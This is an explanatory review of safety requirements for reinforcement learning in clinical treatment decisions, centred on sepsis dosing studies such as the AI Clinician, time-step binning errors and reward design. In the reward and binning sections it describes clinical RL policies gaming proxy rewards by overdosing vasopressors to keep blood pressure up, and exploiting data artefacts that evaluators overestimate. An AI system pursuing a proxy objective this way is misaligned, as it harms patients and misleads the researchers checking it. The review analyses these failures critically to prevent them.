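# Safety requirements for reinforcement learning in clinical decision making

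## Reinforcement learning for treatment decisions and the published guidance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. An algorithm repeatedly chooses an action based on the current situation, observes the result, and learns which choices lead to the best long-run outcome. Many medical problems involve such sequences, and researchers have applied the method to fluid dosing in sepsis, mechanical ventilation, chemotherapy, insulin delivery and HIV treatment, mostly by analysing the records of patients whom doctors had already treated. This produces a treatment policy, which is a rule that recommends the next step for a patient in a given condition. A policy that appears to perform very well on old records can still harm new patients. Since 2018, a small body of published guidance has set out what researchers should establish before such a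 policy influences care.

### The sepsis problem

Much of this guidance relies on one clinical example, the treatment of sepsis. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. It can progress to septic shock, in which intravenous fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure and the patient needs vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. More than 40 percent of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety. Doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, giving fluids until they brought no further improvement and then starting vasopressors if the shock persisted. Specialists still dispute the right balance between the two treatments, and a single pressure target probably does not suit everyone. Excess fluid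 can also collect in the tissues and damage organs later, so a dose that improves blood pressure in the short term may lower the patient's chance of survival.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) shows how to treat fluid and vasopressor dosing as a reinforcement learning problem. It uses data from 19,275 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of admissions to a Boston teaching hospital, and divides each patient's stay into 4-hour steps. At each step, the algorithm chooses a dose of each treatment.

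The *state* is the information available to the algorithm at that moment. The records hold 47 features per patient, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. A full history of these measurements is unwieldy, so researchers compress it, commonly by clustering. A program sorts the 4-hour snapshots into several hundred groups with similar measurements, and the group number becomes the state. The algorithm then cannot distinguish between patients in the same group.

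The *action* is a pair of doses, one of fluid and one of vasopressor. Each dose is either zero or one of four levels that correspond to the quartiles of the doses doctors gave. With five levels for each treatment, there are 25 possible actions. The algorithm does not control antibiotics or anything else the patient receives.

The *reward* is zero at every step except the last, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died. The sepsis studies usually use +100 and −100.

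A *policy*, written π, maps the state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The doctors who produced the records also had a policy in this sense, the *behaviour policy*, although nobody wrote it down and researchers have to estimate it from what the doctors did. The *value* of a policy is the total reward that patients would collect on average if doctors followed it:

V(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

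where T is the last time step. Most studies also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step that passes. Because the reward depends only on survival, a value is really a mortality rate in other units. Gottesman and colleagues give an approximate conversion, in which m is mortality and T now stands for the average number of steps:

V ≈ γ^T × (100 × (1 − m) − 100 × m)

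The doctors' policy has a value of about 30, given γ = 0.95, 13 steps and the 21 percent mortality of their patients. A policy under which nobody died would have a value of about 50.

### Learning from records

In games and robotics, an algorithm usually learns online, by trying actions and observing the results. Doing this with patients would mean giving some of them treatments that may be harmful to find out whether they are. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulation study, calls such risks unjustifiable outside a formal trial. Researchers therefore train algorithms offline, on retrospective data alone, and mostly evaluate them offline too. The same study reviewed 50 healthcare papers on offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 evaluated their policies only on historical data, two used a simulated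 environment, and three ran a prospective trial in humans.

There are exceptions where a wrong action does little harm. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points to phone and wearable systems that adapt exercise prompts or medication reminders. An unhelpful message is only a nuisance, so investigators can randomise messages many times per participant and learn as they go, which they could not do with vasopressor doses.

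Most medical AI in use today makes predictions. A sepsis alarm, for example, estimates which patients will deteriorate. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting what will happen from deciding what should be done. Predictions are much easier to check. A hospital can wait a day and count how often the alarm was right, if staff have not changed treatment in response to it. A recommendation is harder to check because it depends on what would happen under a particular treatment, and the record contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient received.

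A new treatment policy is harder to evaluate when decisions are made in sequence. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that each decision alters both the patient's future health and the remaining treatment options. Three yes-or-no choices already produce eight possible courses of treatment. With 25 actions at each of 13 steps, there are 25¹³, or roughly 1.5 billion billion, and no hospital database covers more than a tiny fraction of them. Any claim about a new policy therefore depends heavily on assumptions about how patients who received one treatment would have responded to another. An accurate model of past patients does not remove this problem, because changing treatment also changes which states patients later pass through, and the model's data may not include those states.

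### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt at the sepsis problem is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (*Nature Medicine*, October 2018). An overlapping team had laid the groundwork a year earlier. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) proposed deriving sepsis treatment policies with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action.

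The AI Clinician itself used a simpler and more transparent method. The team took 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III, with 48 variables for each, and set aside a random fifth. On the remaining four fifths the procedure ran as follows:

- Clustering sorted the 4-hour snapshots into 750 patient states, to which the team added two end states, death and discharge.
- For each state and each of the 25 actions, the team counted how often patients moved to every other state. These counts became transition probabilities, in effect a statistical simulator of sepsis.
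- An algorithm called policy iteration began with a random policy, calculated the value of every state under it, switched to whichever action had the higher value, and repeated this until nothing changed. The reward was survival at 90 days.

The team did this 500 times with different groupings of the patients, producing 500 candidate policies. They estimated each policy's value on the fifth of the patients they had set aside and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound. Finally, they tested that policy on a separate database, the eICU Research Institute database (eRI), with 79,073 admissions at 128 American hospitals. That database did not record 90-day survival, so they used death in hospital as the outcome.

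Komorowski and colleagues claimed that the value of the AI Clinician's choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimates in the test data were 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians. The AI policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the test data received vasopressors 17 percent of the time, but would have received them 30 percent of the time if doctors had followed the recommendations. The study also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. Because the sickest patients tend to get the largest doses, this association cannot show that following the recommendations would have prevented any deaths.

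The headline values can be converted into death rates. The AI Clinician used a discount factor of 0.99, and its training patients had about 14 steps each. If the test patients were similar, the clinicians' value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of roughly 17 percent, close to the 16.4 percent who did die in hospital. The AI policy's value of 84.5 corresponds to between 1 and 2 percent. Even without discounting, it could not exceed 8 percent. Such a large fall from changing the doses of two familiar treatments is hard to believe, particularly as the AI Clinician paper describes 10 to 15 years in which every attempt at a new treatment to reduce sepsis deaths had failed. The estimate therefore needs checking before the policy is credited with the improvement, and much of the guidance is about how to examine such estimates.

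Imperial College London's press release *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* described a system that had analysed the records of 96,000 US patients. That total is correct for the two databases combined, but the policy was learned from fewer than 14,000 admissions at a single hospital. The remaining records were used to choose among candidate policies and to test the one selected.

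The researchers were more guarded, and said in the 2018 paper that the work would need prospective evaluation in clinical trials. After a group led by Jeter published a sharp critique, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready as a medical device". They defended rewarding survival instead of blood pressure on the grounds that trials had shown that improvements in short-term measures such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation can accompany worse long-term survival. They conceded that 4-hour steps were "quite coarse", and called them an initial compromise between the data available and the ability to model rapid changes.

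The AI Clinician only partly prompted the guidance, though it is often treated as the case that did. Gottesman and colleagues posted their 2018 paper that May, five months before the AI Clinician appeared, and worked from the same database and nearly the same formulation. The 2019 guidelines followed within three months of the AI Clinician and cite it as an example of the field. Three of the AI Clinician's creators (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal) co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the guidelines, so the guidance came in part from people who were building these systems and had seen them go wrong. One of their learned policies had recommended minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients, apparently because almost no such patient in the records had gone untreated, so the algorithm had no evidence that this would be disastrous.

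### What the guidance consists of

Gottesman and colleagues wrote their 2018 paper for researchers who design and evaluate these algorithms. They recommend collecting all the information that guided doctors' decisions and having clinicians confirm that nothing important is missing, since statistics alone cannot show this. They advise researchers to limit themselves to actions that doctors took and policies that resemble doctors' practice. They also recommend checking how many patients an estimate actually depends on, which features drive a policy's recommendations, and where those recommendations differ from what doctors did. They think historical data may show which of the doctors' decisions worked best, but will not reveal a brilliant treatment that no doctor tried.

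The 2019 guidelines, a three-page comment in *Nature Medicine*, turn this advice into three questions for anyone reading a study:

- **Did the algorithm have access to all the variables that influence decisions?** If doctors acted on something missing from the data, the analysis can mistake its effect for the effect of treatment. Severely ill patients may get fluids earlier and still die more often, and an analysis that ignores how ill they were would blame the fluids.
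- **How large was the effective sample?** Most evaluation methods give weight only to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have. Every further decision is another chance to disagree, so a cohort of thousands can shrink drastically.
- **Will the system behave prospectively as intended?** A policy can be at fault even with complete data and a perfect evaluation. A reward for blood pressure alone might teach it to overdose vasopressors. Errors in processing the data can distort the reward, and a policy that suits one hospital may fail at another, or at the same hospital a year later once treatment standards have shifted.

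These questions help a reader find the weak points of a finished study, but they do not cover what the researchers should do next if the answers are good. Zhao's September 2026 preprint covers those later steps too, with a six-rung "evidence ladder".

| Rung | What researchers have to establish | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | The decision problem is faithful to clinical practice | Review by clinicians and other stakeholders; reasons for the choice of state, action and reward |
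| Identification | Historical data can support the comparison | Checks on coverage, confounding, missing data and timing |
| Estimation | The policy improves expected outcomes | Several off-policy estimators, with uncertainty and simple baselines |
| Stress testing | The result survives plausible changes | Subgroup, sensitivity and worst-case tests |
| Prospective study | The intervention helps in real workflow | Silent trials, randomised designs, controlled rollout |
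| Lifecycle | The benefit lasts after deployment | Monitoring, response to drift, repeated audits |

Higher rungs depend on the lower ones and do not replace them. For instance, a randomised trial does not fix a badly chosen reward, and may accurately show that the policy achieves the wrong thing. Zhao also proposes a reporting card on which researchers would record the decision context, the objective, the data, the evaluation, the known failures and the most advanced stage of testing they have reached. Based on the evidence from 2018, the AI Clinician's card would list that stage as "external validation", because the team had tested the policy on other hospitals' records but not on patients.

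### What authority it has

No regulator or professional society issued any of the three documents, and developers are not required to follow them; legal duties come from medical device regulation. Zhao states that the card is not a regulatory certification. The ladder is one author's proposal, based on a targeted narrative review that is not presented as comprehensive.

The three documents are also not independent. The 2019 guidelines have seven authors, all of whom co-wrote the 2018 paper, and Zhao cites the guidelines in support of the two lowest rungs. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

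The guidance has to be judged on its arguments, which vary in quality. Some of the advice follows from mathematics: if an evaluation method discards every patient whose treatment departs from the policy, the estimate rests only on the remaining patients, whatever the disease. Other parts generalise from demonstrations on a single sepsis cohort. The order of the ladder's upper rungs is a sensible judgement, but nobody has compared policies that climbed every rung with policies that skipped one, and there are too few prospective trials to do so. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review of decisions about heart pumps and similar devices, adopts several of the same requirements, including the reporting of effective sample size. It states that these requirements come by analogy from other fields and remain untested in its own.

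*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a study that applies offline reinforcement learning to diuretic drugs, says the field still has no clear guide for practitioners and offers its own pipeline as a blueprint. Guidance that researchers know about can also fail to prevent errors. The 2019 guidelines warned in general terms about errors in data processing. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) described research by Shengpu Tang and colleagues, who found that the large majority of sepsis papers from the past decade, including their own earlier work, had misaligned their data in time, so that algorithms sometimes used a later event to predict an earlier one.

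## Framing the decision and checking the data

The timing errors that Shengpu Tang and colleagues found in sepsis studies arose while researchers were turning hospital records into training data. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns from a table in which each row holds a state, the action that followed, a reward and the next state, and researchers have to construct every entry from the records. A mistake in the table affects the policy and usually its evaluation too, because most studies estimate a policy's value from data they prepared in the same way.

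### Orders, deliveries and gaps

Zhao points out that an "action" in an electronic health record may be an order for treatment rather than its delivery. Suppose a drug lowers mortality from 30 to 20 percent in patients who receive it, and one order in five never reaches the patient, for reasons unrelated to how ill the patient is. Mortality among patients with an order is then 22 percent, so the drug appears to save 8 lives per hundred when it saves 10. This error is modest and fairly predictable, but it becomes less predictable when the patient's condition explains the missed dose. A nurse may hold a drug because the patient has improved, or the patient may die before the pharmacy sends it. An analysis that counts orders as doses would then include recoveries the drug did not cause or deaths it had no chance to prevent.

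*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a paper on chronic disease management, models this gap by separating a clinician's willingness to start a treatment from the probability that the clinic then delivers it. These partly hidden quantities determine which actions are available. In a hospital, researchers can often use administration records instead of orders, which is simpler. Orders are sometimes the right choice, since a system that advises doctors influences what they order. But an effect estimated from orders applies to a new hospital only if ordered treatments go undelivered there at about the same rate.

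Missing values cause a related problem. Laboratory tests are done only when someone orders them, so frequent lactate tests suggest a worried doctor and a 12-hour gap suggests a calm one. Zhao warns that filling in the gaps can erase this information about clinical attention or create artificial trajectories. The usual method carries the last value forward. If a patient's lactate was 4.1 at 08:00 and nobody measured it again until 20:00, the table will show 4.1 at every treatment decision in between, although the true level is unknown.

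*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) carries values forward but adds features for the time since the last measurement, so the algorithm can tell fresh readings from stale ones. This is better, but it makes the policy rely partly on the staff's testing habits, which may change once the system is in use. If doctors request fewer lactate tests because they rely on the system to monitor the patient, a long gap no longer means that the patient looked stable. Zhao asks studies to state whether recommendations alter documentation or future training data.

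### Summarising the patient

Every reinforcement learning algorithm assumes that the state contains all the relevant information in the patient's history. Gottesman and colleagues show that this assumption is hard to meet even for one drug. To predict the response to a vasopressor, a doctor might need the last dose, the cumulative dose or the timing of every dose, depending on the clinical problem.

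Gottesman and colleagues also measured how much the summary matters by changing a seemingly minor detail, the random starting points of the k-means clustering method. Different starting points give somewhat different groups of patients. The researchers sorted the current measurements into 100 clusters, learned a sepsis policy, and repeated the process four times with new random starts. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26 ± 5 percent of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original policy fell to 14 ± 2 percent. The patients and the learning method were the same throughout. Policies that picked at random among 25 equally likely actions would agree 4 percent of the time.

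Exact agreement is a strict measure because it counts neighbouring doses as a disagreement, and the choice between two doses may not matter when their estimated values are almost the same. Even so, the recommendation for most treatment decisions changed with the random start, which is not a clinical reason to choose a dose. Choosing the best-scoring policy from many clusterings, as the AI Clinician team did with 500, does not solve this problem, because other policies with similar scores may recommend something else for the same patient.

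Newer studies often replace the clusters with a neural network that summarizes the patient's history. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compresses 38 features and past treatments into a list of 128 numbers, using a network trained to reconstruct the current measurements and predict the next ones. This preserves information about the past that a cluster of current readings discards. Zhao cautions that a compact state can predict well without preserving the characteristics that determine how a patient responds to treatment. For example, knowing that a patient has a heart condition that makes extra fluid dangerous may barely improve the average prediction of the next blood pressure, so the network can drop that information even though the right dose depends on it. If the summary loses the severity of the illness, it also introduces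 confounding.

### Choosing the available actions

In another experiment, Gottesman and colleagues gave an agent control over a single decision, when to intubate a patient. Limiting the options makes the learning problem easier. The agent recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed additional care, and intubation was the only treatment it could recommend. When the researchers trained an agent that could also recommend fluids and vasopressors, the overuse disappeared.

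Without that second experiment, a reader could have mistaken the result for evidence that doctors intubate too late. The standard sepsis formulation may have a milder form of the same weakness, since it offers only fluids and vasopressors. A policy might raise the fluid dose for a patient who actually needs a different antibiotic. Researchers can test for this by adding other plausible treatments to the policy's options and checking whether the recommendation changes.

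The dose levels need similar attention. Most doses in the sepsis data are small and a few are very large. If researchers divide them into quartiles, the lower levels cluster near zero and the top level runs from moderate doses to extreme ones, so a recommendation for the top level does little to specify the dose. Sun and Tang use clinical boundaries instead. Their upper vasopressor levels begin at 0.08, 0.20 and 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and their upper fluid levels at 125, 250 and 500 mL per hour. The highest levels still have no upper limit. The action also records only the maximum vasopressor dose within each step, so it does not distinguish a ten-minute peak from a four-hour infusion at the same rate.

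### Setting the reward

Survival is the most important outcome in sepsis, but a reward based only on survival is hard to learn from. A patient may go through 20 treatment decisions before the outcome is known, and the outcome doesn't show which decisions helped. An intermediate reward gives feedback at every step. Blood pressure is an obvious candidate because staff measure it constantly and doctors already aim for a target.

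Suppose a policy earns one point for every 4-hour step in which mean arterial pressure stays above 65 mmHg. It earns 13 points for a patient who stays above 65 for 13 steps and dies a week later, but only 10 for a patient who falls below 65 in three of 13 steps and goes home. Vasopressors raise blood pressure within minutes, so they are the surest way to earn points. The reward subtracts nothing for larger doses or their possible harms, such as poor blood flow to the gut and limbs or a disturbed heart rhythm. The algorithm will therefore favour whichever dose makes a low reading least likely, even for patients who would have managed with less.

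*medR* (2026), a study of reward design for clinical offline reinforcement learning, reports the same tendency more generally. Without a penalty on actions, agents are prone to mask a patient's deterioration with high-intensity treatment. Policies trained on hand-made rewards tended to give higher doses than those trained with a penalty on the amount of treatment. But too large a penalty would teach the algorithm to undertreat.

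Other convenient measures also have flaws. Zhao notes that a reward for short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge, and that a reward for adherence ignores whether the treatment is helping. Mortality depends on how deaths are counted. Gottesman and colleagues count deaths within 90 days and report a mortality of 21 percent. Sun and Tang use the same database but count patients as survivors if they live to discharge or to the end of the extracted record, which stops at most 52 hours after the onset of sepsis. They report a mortality of 5.9 percent. A patient who dies on day 20 counts as a death in the first study but can count as a survivor in the second. The definition may not explain the whole gap, because the cohorts also have different inclusion rules.

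A reward based only on survival also treats all survivors alike. To distinguish good recoveries from bad ones, Tan and colleagues have a language model read discharge summaries and score each patient's course from 1 to 5. They use the scores to compare pairs of patients and learn a reward from these comparisons. The resulting policies were associated with more days free of organ support and faster resolution of shock, with mortality similar to that of policies trained on outcomes. The evidence is retrospective, and the hospital staff who wrote the discharge summaries also gave the treatment that the scores help to judge. Zhao adds that learning a reward from language still involves choosing what to value, and wants researchers to be able to trace each reward term to what a stakeholder asked for.

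Combining several outcomes into one reward requires weights, and Zhao treats sensitivity to those weights as a primary analysis. If a small change in the reward produces a qualitatively different policy, the reward specification has a problem, and researchers have no basis for calling either policy better.

Some treatments should be off limits whatever their estimated benefit, such as a drug to which the patient has a severe allergy. Zhao says that large negative rewards alone should not be used to enforce such exclusions, because optimisation can trade them off against other rewards. The insulin simulation in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, by Frost, Vaidya and Harris, happens to illustrate this. Every 10 minutes at an ideal glucose of about 6.2 mmol/L earns 51 points. If glucose falls below 0.6 or rises above 33.3 mmol/L, the episode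 ends with a penalty of 10,000, which about 33 hours of ideal control would offset. A virtual patient who has 40 ideal hours before glucose falls to a life-threatening level finishes with a total of roughly 2,000 points, while one who spends the full 48 hours at 10.5 mmol/L, just above the target range, finishes slightly below zero.

A larger penalty reduces the problem without removing it. With a penalty of 20,000 points, an action certain to cause a collapse would never be worthwhile, because 48 hours of ideal control earn fewer than 15,000. But actions rarely make a disaster certain. A 1 percent chance of losing 20,000 points lowers the total by 200 on average, which 40 minutes of ideal control would recover. The algorithm must also estimate that chance from records in which the dangerous action may rarely appear. A rule that no benefit can outweigh has to be enforced outside the reward,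 for example by removing the action from the list of options.

### How fixed time steps change the order of events

Hospital events happen at irregular times, but the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes decisions at regular intervals. Researchers usually bin the data, which means dividing the record into equal time windows and combining the events in each. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 did this or resampled the data in a similar way. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as evenly spaced, and one modelled the irregular timing.

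An invented patient on an insulin infusion shows what can go wrong with 4-hour windows. The patient's glucose is 7.0 mmol/L at 09:00 and 7.2 at 11:00, with insulin running at 2 units per hour. The afternoon goes as follows:

- 13:00: glucose is 7.4.
- 14:00: glucose has jumped to 15.0.
- 14:14: a nurse raises the insulin to 5 units per hour.
- 15:30: glucose has come down to 12.4.
- 17:00 and 19:00: glucose is 9.0 and then 7.6.

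The nurse saw a high glucose reading and gave more insulin, and the glucose fell. In the table, the average glucose is 7.1 in the window from 08:00 to 12:00, 11.6 in the window from 12:00 to 16:00, and 8.3 in the window after that. The average insulin rate from 12:00 to 16:00 is 3.3. What the algorithm learns depends on how the researchers combine these averages into a row.

| How researchers build the row | State (glucose) | Action (insulin) | Next state (glucose) |
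|---|---|---|---|
| From the actual events | 15.0 at 14:00 | Raised from 2 to 5 at 14:14 | 12.4 at 15:30 |
| State from the window before the action | 7.1 | Average rises from 2.0 to 3.3 | 11.6 |
| State from the same window as the action | 11.6 | Average rises from 2.0 to 3.3 | 8.3 |

When the state comes from the preceding window, cause and effect appear reversed. The nurse appears to have increased the insulin while glucose was normal, and glucose then rose. An algorithm trained on many such rows could learn that insulin raises glucose.

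When the state comes from the same window as the action, the average of 11.6 includes the 15:30 reading, which nobody had when the nurse changed the dose. The state therefore contains information from the future, even though the row looks sensible. *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) examines this misalignment.

In sepsis data, the leaked information can make the result of a treatment look like the reason for it. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 55 mmHg at noon, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 12:30, and the pressure averages 72 over the next four hours. The misaligned row pairs a pressure of 72 with a high vasopressor dose, as if doctors gave the drug to patients whose pressure was already adequate. The average almost completely hides the dangerous reading that prompted the treatment. A system used at the bedside at noon would have only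 the reading of 55, but it would have been trained on patient states that already reflected treatment.

Sun and Tang describe the corrected arrangement, in which the state summarises everything up to the end of one window and the action comes from the next. Frost and colleagues also describe this as the recommended approach and use it in their own analysis. But it is the arrangement in the second row of the table, so the standard fix for leaked information makes reversal possible.

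Reversal is very common. Frost and colleagues studied 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database. They looked for glucose readings above 10.0 mmol/L that preceded an increase in insulin, and readings below 3.9 mmol/L that preceded a reduction or a stop. They found 39,342 pairs of high readings and increases, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 pairs of low readings and reductions or stops, with a median delay of 8 minutes. Binning reversed the apparent order in over 70 percent of cases, and wider windows made reversal more common.

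Those delays make the figure less surprising. The order of a reading and the response to it is reversed whenever both fall in the same window. If two events are 14 minutes apart and the window boundaries fall at random, the chance that they share a window is 1 − 14/60, or 77 percent, with 1-hour windows and 94 percent with 4-hour windows. The same calculation applies to any treatment that staff adjust within minutes of a measurement, such as vasopressors.

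Averaging also hid many episodes of high and low glucose. Readings of 3.2 and 9.0, for example, average to 6.1, which is normal. In other windows, several insulin adjustments were merged into a single action.

### What binning did to the learned policies

To find out whether these distortions harm patients, Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. They trained an agent to control insulin and chose a version that reached 70 to 80 percent of its best performance to stand in for a competent but imperfect clinician. This version made decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to 2 hours and generated 10 million steps of training data.

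The team made four datasets from these data. One kept the natural intervals, one divided each decision into separate 10-minute decisions, and the other two used 2-hour and 4-hour bins. The team then trained three offline algorithms on each dataset, with 50 runs per combination. Implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning are designed to improve on the recorded treatment while staying close to it, and behavioural cloning imitates it. The team tested the policies in the simulator on six virtual patients who were not in the training data.

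With natural intervals, both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. With 4-hour bins, every agent did worse than the clinician whose data it had learned from, and up to 60 percent worse than agents trained on the unprocessed data. Agents trained with 2-hour bins performed in between but also did not beat the clinician. A simple navigation game gave very similar results.

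The retrospective evaluation did not detect the failure. Frost and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which trains a model to predict a policy's future reward from existing records. On binned data, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved in the simulator. The policy had learned to exploit patterns that binning created, and FQE overestimated its returns because the test data contained the same patterns. A research team with only the records would have judged the policy excellent and might have proposed a clinical trial.

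The 10-minute data produced a different result. FQE was reasonably accurate, but the policies still performed poorly, and only implicit Q-learning improved modestly on the clinician. This is probably partly because an agent trained on these data learns to choose doses that it can change after 10 minutes, whereas in use a dose may run for two hours.

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural intervals between decisions, so the algorithm learns from some rows in which a dose runs for 10 minutes and others in which it runs for much longer. To handle this, they recommend a semi-Markov decision process, in which each row also records Δt, the time until the next decision. The discount factor γ becomes γ^Δt, so a longer wait discounts the next state's value more. With the simulator's factor of 0.99 per 10 minutes, the next state's value after a 2-hour wait is multiplied by 0.99¹², or about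 0.89.

The size of the loss may not be the same in hospitals. The simulated intervals were random, while clinicians return sooner to patients who worry them. The simulator also records far fewer variables than an intensive care unit, and the authors acknowledge that this may have made the agents more sensitive to lost information. The study did not test algorithms that first build a model of the patient, as the AI Clinician did. However, the reversal comes from real records and does not depend on the simulator.

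### Whether shorter steps are enough

Sun and Tang list 13 earlier sepsis studies, of which ten used only 4-hour time steps, two used only 1-hour steps and one used both. They then ran what they believe is the first systematic comparison of step lengths, testing 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays. They scaled the dose levels to the step length and kept the rest of the procedure the same.

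A policy that acts every hour and one that acts every 8 hours are hard to compare fairly because they produce different kinds of data. Sun and Tang therefore tested each policy on data with each of the four step lengths, converting its actions to match. They turned a 4-hour recommendation into four identical hourly ones. To convert an hourly recommendation to a longer step, they repeated it across the window, added up the fluid and took the highest vasopressor level.

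The study's reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting during evaluation, so a policy's value is its estimated survival percentage. The clinicians' value was 94.09. The table shows results with 95 percent confidence intervals for the more stable set of policies on two of the four test sets. The effective samples come from a test group of roughly 2,750 patients.

| Policy's step | Value on 1-hour data | Effective sample | Value on 4-hour data | Effective sample |
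|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 48 | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 47 | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 26 | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 50 | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the 1-hour and 2-hour policies gave the best and most stable performance overall, but the advantage is small. Across all four test sets, 15 of the 16 confidence intervals for these policies include the clinicians' value, and on 4-hour data the differences between step lengths almost disappear. When the researchers changed how the learning algorithm modelled the clinicians' behaviour, the trends changed and more of the policies fell below the clinicians' value.

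Shorter steps also make evaluation harder because they create more decisions per patient, which shrinks the effective sample. This is why the 1-hour estimates are based on so few patients. A developer who judged only by the stability of the estimate would tend to prefer long steps, even though they distort the order of events more.

The comparison does not contradict the simulation, because Sun and Tang evaluated binned policies on binned records, the kind of test in which FQE gave misleading estimates in the simulator. Their results show that the time step affects how well a policy appears to perform, but cannot show which step would be safest for patients. Even their shortest step, 1 hour, would put most quick responses in the same window as the readings that prompted them. The case for finer timing therefore rests mainly on the reversal in the MIMIC-IV records and on the simulation, which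 no one has yet repeated for sepsis.

### What the data must preserve

Clustering and binning both merge distinct histories. Some of these merges are harmless, but others make it impossible to evaluate a policy, however many patients the data include. In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) work out which distinctions matter when there is a single decision and the full history contains every confounder.

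Let μ(a | h) be the probability that doctors chose action a for a patient with history h, and π(a | h) the probability under the new policy. The evaluation weight is their ratio:

w(h, a) = π(a | h) / μ(a | h)

The released data determine the new policy's value if and only if, for every action, all the histories merged into one record have the same weight. If the weights differ, identical data can come from two different realities in which the policy has different values.

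A dataset might merge patients with rising and falling lactate, in equal numbers. Suppose doctors gave a vasopressor to half of each group, and the new policy would give it only to patients with rising lactate. The weight for the vasopressor is then 2 in the rising group and 0 in the falling group. The merged data show 70 percent survival both with and without the drug. If the drug helps when lactate is rising and harms when it is falling, survival could be 90 percent with the right choice and 50 percent with the wrong one, and the new policy would achieve 90 percent. If the drug has the opposite effects, the policy would achieve 50 percent. Both possibilities fit the merged data equally well, so adding more patients to it would not show which is true.

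Lee and colleagues also calculate how bad the ambiguity can get. For an outcome between 0 and 1, the widest possible range of values within a merged record is

Ω = min over c of max over h of Σₐ μ(a | h) · |w(h, a) − cₐ|

where c holds one number per action, chosen to lie as close as possible to the weights of all the merged histories. If the weights are identical, Ω is 0. In the lactate example, the best choice is 1 for both actions, which makes Ω equal to 1. In the worst case, then, the data would be compatible with any survival rate from 0 to 100 percent.

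For their test on real health data, Lee and colleagues used HeartSteps, a programme that sends people suggestions for physical activity. A later version of the programme used a threshold of fewer than 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. They took 6,590 time points with minute-by-minute step counts, grouped the counts into wider bins, and checked whether they could still tell which side of the threshold a person was on. This was unclear for about 7 percent of the time points with 5-minute bins and about half with 30-minute bins, though the 30-minute figure depended somewhat on where the bins began. Adding the 40-minute total back to the record resolved every case.

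A coarse dataset can therefore support a particular evaluation if it keeps the information that the policy and the doctors acted on, whereas a detailed record may lack an item the evaluation needs. Evaluation is harder in sepsis than in this single-decision setting because merged histories can introduce errors at each of a dozen or more decisions. Researchers who publish only a binned sepsis table limit which policies others can evaluate with it.

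### Checks a study should document

Readers cannot tell from the phrase "aggregated data into 4-hour intervals" alone whether the state and the action came from the same window. A methods section should include enough detail for readers to detect each of the failures above.

| Part of the data | What to report |
|---|---|
| Treatments given | Whether the data record orders or deliveries, and how many orders have no matching delivery |
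| Missing values | How often staff measured each variable, how long the researchers carried old values forward, and whether another method changes the policy |
| State | How often recommendations agree after a new random start, and what clinicians thought was missing |
| Available actions | Which treatments the formulation leaves out, whether adding them changes the recommendations, and how wide a range the top dose level covers |
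| Reward | The exact outcome and follow-up period, who chose it, how the policy changes under reasonable alternatives, and which safety rules stand outside it |
| Timing | The latest measurement in each state and the start of the action it precedes, how many readings share a window with the response to them, and results with natural intervals or shorter steps |

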